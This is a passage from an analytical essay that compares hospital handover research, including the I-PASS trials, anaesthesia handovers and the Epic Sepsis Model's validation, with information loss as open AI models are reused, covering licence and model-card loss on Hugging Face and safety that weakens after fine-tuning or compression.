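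The clinicians knew the method was new when they judged it. UW Medicine, which ran the trial, reports that 73% of them thought it improved communication and safety, but that the study did not measure effects on patients, such as length of stay or deaths. Feeling prepared is useful in itself, but it doesn't show that a handover worked, since the Chicago interns were also satisfied with handovers that had failed.

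The other stepped-wedge trial, *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020), did measure harm. It introduced a Spanish version of the full I-PASS programme in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Receivers read back a summary of what they had heard in 87.6% of handovers, up from 1.3% before the programme. The share of written notes that stated how sick the patient was rose from 0.7% to 94.5%.

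The rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both before and after the change. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.74 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 26% or an increase of up to 34%. A 30% reduction, as in the nine-hospital study, falls just outside that range, which is evidence against an equally large effect in those units. However, the trial included only six units, and the researchers had planned it to detect a much larger drop.

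The staff did not notice an improvement either. Before the programme, 41.5% agreed that important information was often lost at shift changes, and 44.8% agreed after it. This result makes it harder to dismiss the unchanged harm rate as a failure of measurement, although people may judge more strictly once a course has taught them what a good handover contains.

The Argentine trial is the clearest case of handovers becoming more complete without reducing harm to patients. Intensive care staff may watch their patients so closely that they catch whatever the handover missed. Many of the added items may also have been ones the receiver already knew or could look up. In terms of the four stages of loss, the programme raised the share of information that people passed on, but the trial provides no evidence that the extra information changed enough decisions to protect patients. This suggests that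 filling in every heading of a model card may not reduce operators' mistakes.

### Does the handover itself cause harm?

A better handover can prevent only the harm that handovers cause. The closest studies of whether handovers cause harm come from operating theatres, where one anaesthetist sometimes takes over from another during an operation. Researchers there can compare patients who had a handover with patients who had none, which is not possible on a ward where every patient is handed over when the shift changes.

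*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined 14 studies with more than a million patients in total. Thirteen used past hospital records, and one was a randomised trial. In the eight studies that measured deaths and complications together, the pooled risk was 44% higher for patients who had a handover (95% confidence interval 23% to 69%).

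The handovers may not have caused all of this, because long operations are more dangerous and also more likely to run past the end of a shift. The studies adjusted for differences such as age, illness and length of surgery, but records rarely capture everything that makes a case difficult. In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, patients who had handovers did worse before adjustment, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for illness, the length of the operation and whether it took place in the evening or at a weekend.

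The 44% figure is also hard to reconcile with the studies behind it. Zou and colleagues list each study's own adjusted result, and for six of the eight the main estimates lie between an 11% reduction and a 12% increase. A weighted average of these results could reach 44% only if the other two studies dominated it. The pooled figure may therefore include unadjusted results and so partly reflect how sick the patients were. All 13 observational studies scored 8 out of 9 on a standard quality scale, but those scores do not rule out this problem.

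Some individual studies still give cause for concern. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* covered 102,156 heart operations in Ontario and found more deaths after handovers, at 30 days and at one year. Zou and colleagues give the increase at 30 days as 50%. But only 1.9% of these patients had a handover, and such rare cases may be unusual in other ways, such as running late because of complications.

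The HandiCAP trial, which Melanie Meersch and colleagues published in 2022, avoided this problem by assigning handovers at random. It included 1,817 patients with serious illnesses who were having major operations in 12 German hospitals. Half were assigned a complete change of anaesthetist during surgery and half kept the same one. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication.

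The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Zou and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.10 for the odds ratio, which is hard to reconcile with an increase in the odds of more than about 10%. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence of little or no harm than the Vancouver trial provides about the value of training.

These were also ordinary handovers, and none of the hospitals had a standard protocol. But in a talk that Rethinking Clinical Trials summarised, Meersch said that the researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how, which may have made the handovers better than usual. The trial left out operations at night and at weekends, when tired staff might lose more information but a patient might also gain the most from a rested anaesthetist.

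HandiCAP suggests that losing information need not hurt the patient if the receiver can make up for it. An anaesthetist who takes over during surgery can see the patient, check the heartbeat and blood pressure on monitors, and ask the surgeon questions. A doctor who takes over a ward at night may not see a patient until a nurse calls. An organisation that takes over an AI system is probably closer to the ward doctor, since many AI failures, such as an invented sentence in a transcript, give no visible sign.

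### Which parts of the programme matter

Starmer acknowledges that combining seven parts in one programme makes it impossible to tell which were essential. A hospital that wanted to save money would not know whether to drop the posters, the workshop or the read-back. The other trials do not settle this either, because the Argentine units introduced everything together and the Vancouver teams got training, a list, selection rules and a meeting place at once.

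Smaller studies have tested some parts of structured handover separately. *Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of handovers between surgical doctors. Eleven tested a document or electronic tool alone, three tested staff education alone, and one tested a change in procedure alone. Seven used a memory aid such as I-PASS, but always with another intervention.

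Written documents are the best-supported way to make handovers complete. All 11 studies in the review that found significant improvements in written content had introduced a document. This fits the Bristol experiment, in which a typed sheet preserved almost every fact. One of the review's two randomised trials tested a computerised patient list. The list shortened ward rounds by 1.5 minutes per patient, and doctors missed fewer patients. The trial found no reduction in harm, but it was too small to detect a modest effect.

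A checklist for handover conversations may also help, but perhaps not by much. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, a pilot study of operating theatre staff, those who used a checklist left out 12% to 14% of the information on average, compared with 15% to 17% for those without one. Both groups had left out about 17% to 18% before the study, so they had less room to improve than the Toronto wards.

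Training on its own can change how people hand over. The other randomised trial in the surgical review found that practice in simulations improved trainees' performance. Tam and colleagues cite one study in which simulation training for children's doctors made no significant difference to emergency calls or transfers to intensive care, and another in which face-to-face handovers did not improve outcomes for adult patients. Neither result proves that the practice it tested is useless, because emergencies are rare and have many causes.

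Read-back and contingency plans are harder to assess because none of the trials above compared handovers that differed only in whether they included one of them. The Chicago results give some reason to expect both to help. In the nine-hospital study, both became more common at every hospital, including the three where errors did not fall significantly. That does not show that they failed, but their separate value is still unknown.

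Much of the wider research is too weakly designed to answer such questions. Ryan and colleagues found that 38 of the 41 surgical studies compared results before and after a change. The average study met 53% of their quality criteria, and only one study had calculated in advance how many patients it needed. Study quality had not improved over the previous decade. Seven studies measured harm to patients, and only one of them found a significant reduction.

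Small before-and-after studies are still appearing. Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, audited the method at a teaching hospital in Sudan. In *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, 13 staff answered questions before their training and about a week after it. Such studies can help a hospital see whether its staff have adopted a method. A week is too short to learn whether they will keep using it, and 13 people are too few to learn whether patients benefit.

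A more useful trial would give every ward the same training and written sheet, then randomly assign wards to add a read-back, contingency plans, both, or neither. Researchers could then estimate the effect of each practice separately. They could also count misunderstandings and missed tasks, which are more common than injuries and so can be studied with fewer patients.

All the hospitals in the nine-hospital study of I-PASS combined the template with other measures. Senior doctors watched the trainees and corrected them, and each receiver had to answer the sender. For AI, the most direct counterpart of I-PASS would be a fixed template for model cards. If the benefit in hospitals came from the supervision and the replies, a template that a builder fills in and publishes would leave out the source of that benefit.

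## Open models passed from hand to hand on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, a developer downloads a stranger's model, changes it or builds it into a program, and publishes the result for others to use. These handovers lack the supervision and replies of those in the I-PASS hospitals, but they leave public records, so researchers can count some of what gets lost.

A chain usually starts with a dataset. A builder trains a model on it, and other people make derivative models by training that model further (fine-tuning), compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or merging it with another model. At the end, a developer, called the integrator, writes an application that runs one of these models and shares the code on GitHub, a site for software projects.

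Chains of derived models can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model, 13 by compression and 5 by fine-tuning. The other 128 all descend from two of those 18, so an omission from either of those two models' cards could affect many later models.

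Each dataset and model has a public page, which may include a licence label, a card and the name of the parent model. Researchers can compare a parent's page with its child's, much as the Bristol researchers could check each doctor's version against the facts they had written.

### Licences that restrict use

The licence is the easiest item to trace because it is a short, standard label. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, as long as anyone who passes the work on includes the licence text and copyright notice. Licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licence, forbid certain uses, which may include surveillance or medical decision-making. They commonly require developers to include the same terms with whatever they build. Because developers must pass these limits on, one might expect them to survive better than a warning in a model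 card.

A restrictive licence on a dataset or model rarely reaches the application built from it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They sorted the licences into categories and checked whether each category reappeared at the next step. AI licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and permissive licences replaced them in 77.9%. Permissive licences lasted the whole chain, from dataset to application, 95.1% of the time, while each of the more restrictive categories did so less than 7% of the time.

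StarCoder, an open model that writes computer code, has an AI licence. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used it and declared a recognised licence of their own. Of these, 314 dropped the AI licence and 7 (2.2%) kept it. A company that checks the licence of one of the 314 before using it will probably find a permissive one, which gives it no reason to look for forbidden uses. To find them, the company would have to notice which model the application runs, go to that model's page and read the terms.

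The 4.2% figure covers only applications that declare a licence. Among chains where the model has a known licence, about a quarter end in an application that declares none. If the same is true of AI-licensed models, the survival rate across all applications is closer to 3%.

The 95.1% for permissive licences may be mostly coincidence rather than a sign of careful record-keeping. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier study by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains the figures needed to check this.

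| Kind of licence on the model | Applications with the same kind | Share of all application licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft (derived works must use the same licence) | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| AI licence | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If developers ignored the model's licence and picked their usual one, the two columns of percentages would match. The columns nearly match for permissive licences, but applications built on copyleft models are four times as likely as others to have a copyleft licence. Some developers evidently respond to a model's licence when they know what it requires. Copyleft has been common in ordinary software for decades, and companies have tools that warn them about it. Jewitt and colleagues found no equivalent tool that tracks an AI licence from Hugging Face to GitHub.

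A third study from the group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that only 3.2% of permissively labelled models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, so most of the loss happens before a model reaches an application. Of the 2,104 links to applications from the models that had both, only 121 (5.75%) preserved the notice. The small duty that a permissive licence imposes therefore seems to get lost about as often as an AI licence does.

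Derivative models seem to keep the original licence more often than applications do, perhaps because parent and derivative are on the same site and use the same label field. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. But that figure covers all licences, including permissive ones, so the rate for AI licences could be much higher. When licences did change, they tended to become more permissive. For example, Google's Gemma licence was most often replaced with Apache 2.0 or MIT, although its terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of those terms.

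### Why another figure is 35.5%

The 2025 study is better known for finding that 35.5% of links between a model and an application broke the model's licence terms. The later study implies that 95.8% of AI licences disappear at the same step, but the two percentages have different denominators.

The 35.5% is a share of all 362,424 links for which the researchers could classify both licences. Most of those links start from a model with a permissive licence, which an application can hardly contradict. Out of every 100 links, about 31 start from a model with an AI licence, and nearly all of these lose it. About 5 more have some other conflict, such as a commercial-use licence on top of a non-commercial model, and the other 64 have none. The 4.2% is a share of only the links that start with an AI licence. It should be compared with the 2025 study's 0.4% in the table, which is the worse result.

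The studies also used different samples, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.4% and 4.2%. The later study includes only models that declare their training data, and it counts a model once for every combination of dataset and application. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. That model has a permissive licence, so it affects the 95.1% more than the 4.2%, but both figures reflect a few popular models more than a typical one.

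Counts of legal conflicts also depend on how the researchers read the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules from a European Commission tool, which do not cover the special terms of AI licences, the 35.5% fell to 3.2%. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues examined 12,180 GitHub projects and found at least one conflict in 52% of supply chains, using a broader definition that included missing licences and differences between MIT and Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers responsible, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time of writing. The survival rate is a simpler measure because it depends only on whether the same kind of licence is still there.

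### What a licence label misses

A lost label is weak evidence that a developer did not know about the restrictions. The label on an application describes its code, and many applications download the model from Hugging Face when they run instead of containing it. A developer might reasonably put an MIT licence on the code and mention the model's terms in the instructions. Jewitt and colleagues would count this as a loss because they tracked labels, not the full text of each project. A developer may also keep a label without having read it.

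Licences also cover only limits on use, not failure modes or evaluation caveats. A low survival rate for AI licences suggests that warnings may disappear too, but it does not measure how many do.

The sample is also narrow. Only 7.1% of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training data, and 29.6% named a base model. Builders who disclose these things may be more or less careful than others about passing on terms, so the survival rates for the rest of the site could be higher or lower.

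Sometimes a chain makes a model's licensing look more certain than it is. In the 2026 study, 62.3% of chains included at least one item with no declared licence. When a dataset had no declared licence, the model trained on it still had a definite one 88.8% of the time. Someone who sees "Apache 2.0" on such a model may assume that the data's owners agreed to it. This resembles the false facts that appeared in spoken handovers in Pothier's simulation. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the steps from an unlicensed dataset to a licensed model, so clarifying the status of a few popular datasets would help a great deal.

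Developers can ask questions on a model's discussion page. Wang and colleagues sorted 592 discussions about licences and found that questions about what a licence means or allows made up 21.1% of the discussions on language models, compared with 3.6% of those on ordinary software. On GitHub, 61% of licence issues closed within a day, while half of those about language models on Hugging Face were still open after two years.

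### Model cards get shorter

Laufer and colleagues also compared model cards. Two thirds of all models had one, with a median length of about 240 words. When a parent model and its child both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

About 30% of derivatives had a card containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models but not compressed or merged ones, so they probably come from fine-tuning software that writes a card when training finishes. Such software can record the training settings, but it can't record that the developer saw the model give strange answers or that the test questions were all in English.

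A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since the developer of a compressed model might sensibly link to the parent's card instead of copying it. The comparison also counts a parent once for each of its children, so the long cards of a few popular models from large companies may weigh heavily in the average. Part of the difference in length would then be between companies and hobbyists rather than between parents and children. Length also doesn't show which sentences were left out. A more direct test would check whether each limitation listed in a parent's card appears in the cards of its descendants.

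The most popular models nearly always have model cards, but their contents vary. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the audit found | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
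| Some mention of safety | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is a high estimate because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, some as broad as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". A card that praised a model's capabilities in French could count as mentioning safety. Cards that did discuss risks often used general statements such as "may generate harmful content", without describing what the builder had tested, which failures it had seen or what had triggered them. A hospital or a bank can do little with a sentence that applies to every language model, but it could use a warning as specific as OpenAI's about Whisper's invented text.

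The 21.2% partly reflects usage policies that exist but aren't mentioned on the cards. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their cards do not refer to it. If they did, the share would almost double, to 40.4%. Even then, the policy might have little legal force, because most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without restricting use. Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy must be part of the licence to be enforceable. But including restrictions in the licence may not make them more visible. StarCoder's are part of its licence, and the labels of nearly all the applications still omitted them.

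A model's popularity did not predict how much its model card covered. The company behind the model mattered more, with Meta's and Google's cards using more of the safety keywords than Alibaba's. An operator therefore can't assume from a large number of downloads that earlier users had good information.

### Why people leave things out

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in GitHub projects. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. About 65% said that time pressure often or always got in the way of documentation, and about 40% said the same of the technical complexity of recording every detail. Only about 13% said they often or always held back for fear of helping competitors.

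Some producers may also underestimate how much consumers want documentation. Twenty-eight percent of producers said that a lack of demand for detailed documentation often or always kept them from writing it. Yet consumers rated documentation slightly above every other factor in choosing a model, and 32% listed poor documentation among their three main worries.

Producers and consumers also disagreed significantly about where to put 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey. For example, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README, a project's introductory text file, while 42% of consumers expected them in a configuration file. A consumer who looks in the wrong file may conclude that nobody wrote the settings down.

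Some of this disagreement may only be about names. On Hugging Face, the model card is the README file, but the survey listed them as separate answers. When 65% of producers said that test results go in the README and 38% of consumers said they expect them in the model card, many may have meant the same page, so the count of 16 probably overstates how often people look in the wrong place.

Consumers who cannot find what they need search papers and forums, run small tests or switch to another model. This recovers some of the information lost from the documents. But most of the consumers in the survey were developers, who know how to test a model, while a manager who buys the finished application may not. Even among the developers, only 31% had ever traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, and the ancestry in a family like Granite's extends well beyond that.

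The survey is small, and only 5% to 7% of the people invited took part. Those who replied may care more about documentation than those who didn't, so 22% could be too high for producers in general.

### Safety results that do not carry over

A parent model's test results may no longer be accurate for a model derived from it, just as OpenAI's warning may no longer have been accurate after Nabla's retraining. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Builders adjust these numbers so that the model refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning then changes the same numbers for a different purpose, and compression rounds them. Either can weaken the refusals without the developer intending it.

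Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as a known problem, but think that most well-meaning developers who fine-tune models are probably unaware of it.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared small models that people had published on Hugging Face with the safety-trained versions released by Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's version. The Qwen models showed no average drop.

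The Llama average covers eight models, but one is Meta's own model from before its safety training, which isn't a derivative of the safer version. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points. The other seven range from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6, and somebody had deliberately altered one of them to stop it refusing requests. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular derivative, and someone choosing among the seven would need test results for the one they planned to use.

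Compression can do more damage, and the damage is easier to miss. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small models at various levels of compression. In nine of the compressed versions, writing quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A developer who checked only writing quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that store each weight in four bits.

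The mildest forms of compression changed refusals by less than three points, so the damage is avoidable. The study used other AI models to judge the answers. The largest models it tested had about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and larger models might hold up better. But small compressed models are the ones people run on their own computers, where no company is watching the output.

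Merging models raises the same issue. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending a safety-trained model with its untuned base version lowered its score on a test of toxic text, while its score on hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that this creates no new danger, because anyone can already download the base version. That is a reasonable point about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help an operator who chose the merged model because of the safety-trained parent's results.

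Developers can test a model's safety again after fine-tuning, but one test may not be enough. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems was safer than its parent on one benchmark and less safe on another. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up also produced surprisingly different safety results. A developer who publishes a single favourable result in good faith could therefore mislead the next user.

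Developers can therefore lose a warning that still applies when they shorten a card, or pass on a result that no longer applies when they copy it. Chae and colleagues propose a card template to address both problems. It includes a statement that safety results apply only to the exact version tested, and the developer of a derivative marks which parts of the old card still hold and which need new tests. It also has a space for listing whatever nobody has tested, which serves the same purpose as "nothing to do" in an I-PASS action list. They have not tried the template on developers, though, and it is long, so people who already lack the time to fill in a short card may well leave most of it blank.

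## A sepsis prediction model in hospitals

A model's test results can stop applying when a new operator uses it on different people, even if nobody has changed the model. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example, a warning score that Epic Systems, an American software company, supplies with its electronic patient records. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

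By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That year, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. It performed much worse than Epic had documented.

### What the score does and what Epic told hospitals

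Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the record. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. A low threshold produces more alerts, but a high one may miss some patients (MedCity News, 2021). Michigan used a threshold of 6. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

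Epic described each of its models to customers in a "model brief", similar to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 of these briefs, including the one for sepsis. All 12 defined what the model predicts, described where the training data came from and explained how to use the model in patient care. None gave a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty, and at most one included a warning about when to stop using the model.

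Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so a perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) treat Epic's range as a 95% confidence interval in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. But Lu and colleagues found no such interval in the brief, so the range may only be the spread across Epic's three test sites.

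### The test at Michigan

The Michigan researchers checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The scores had an AUROC of 0.63.

Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results at a threshold of 6 look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

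Three standard measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert: 22 / 66 = 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who did not: 775 / 934 = 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis: 22 / 181 = 12%.

Staff would therefore have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. That number depends on both the model and how common sepsis is. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones, or roughly 26 patients to check for each case. A positive predictive value measured in one hospital may not hold in another, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

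Eight is also a low estimate because it assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they checked again each time a score exceeded 6, they would have to assess 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Many of the patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them, or about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays, had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged about 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 as patients doctors might otherwise have missed. The study did not measure how long each check takes or how much harm a delay would cause, so it does not establish whether finding these patients justifies the extra work.

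### Epic's reply

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports Epic's response that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold.

Tuning the alert threshold matters, but it is a weak objection to the main finding. A committee at Michigan's hospital had chosen a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases at 6 and would have missed more. Raising the threshold also would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

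Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures and information about training on its website. If so, hospitals had access to some of what they needed to know.

### Why the figures differed

Part of the gap comes from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, while the researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

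The definition of sepsis can change the results a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, using three common definitions. With the same patients and scores, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. They also cite a study of the original version that defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

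Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by changing which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
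|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from having less information about a patient early on, rather than from copying doctors' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The difficulty of predicting early may therefore explain more than half of the original model's drop.

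These figures are easy to misread. *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described the 0.87 as meaning that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. A manager who read the 0.62 the same way would expect the model to find 62% of cases, but it found only 38%.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three organisations that it did not name. In a later study of nine other hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

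Patel and colleagues combined the nine-hospital study with the two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This may be a little low. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so the average probably counts some patients twice, and it leaves out the study that found 0.83. Epic's range seems to have been achievable in some hospitals but a poor guide to how well the model would perform in any particular one.

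### What hospitals could have known

By March 2021, a hospital could have read in Epic's brief how the company defined sepsis and what kind of setting the data came from. An administrator could also have seen that antibiotics were among the inputs. A data scientist might have put these facts together and worried that alerts would come too late. But a busy manager wouldn't infer that from a statement that the training cases came from billing codes, which, like many of the facts the Chicago interns failed to get across, came without advice on what to do about it.

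The definition and the data source therefore passed the first two of the four stages of loss, at least for customers who looked them up. If they had no effect, it was because hospitals did not read the brief, did not understand it, or did not act on it. None of these studies collected evidence from hospital managers on which of these happened. The measures of uncertainty were lost at the first stage, since the brief did not contain them.

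It is harder to tell whether knowledge of the size of the timing effect was lost in the handover. Kamran and colleagues say that researchers had not investigated it before, and it is unclear whether Epic had. If Epic did not know the size, nothing was lost, and someone had to discover it by testing.

### The redesigned model

Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. STAT obtained company documents, described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which show that Epic also began to recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients.

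The new version predicts sepsis better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the system, and the new one had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. All four systems had trained the new version on their own patients, but its performance still varied between them.

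| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that threshold | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms.

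The last column reflects a known failure mode. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, detecting 60% of the remaining cases means detecting only about 42% of all cases. Doctors may spot many of the excluded cases without help, but a hospital that relied on the 60% figure would overestimate the model.

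The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's check and found little or no drop in AUROC when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, so their conclusion that there was no significant drop is a little too favourable.

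False alarms remain a problem. Dutta and colleagues found that, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits, so clinicians would have to check about nine patients to find each true case. The model caught a far larger share of cases than in the 2021 Michigan test, with a similar number of checks per case, although the patients and definitions differed.

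Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the alert burden depends on what researchers count. They tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues got higher AUROCs for individual scores (0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours), perhaps because their hospitals had trained the model locally or because their method differed.

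The two studies also support different approaches to repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts temporarily after the first, and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. In Tuttle's data, the same pause lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital would need to test a pause on its own data before adopting it.

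Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version of the model, while 95 used the new one. Some may have tested the original and found that it works for them, but its published record gives those that haven't good reason to check.

### Testing before use

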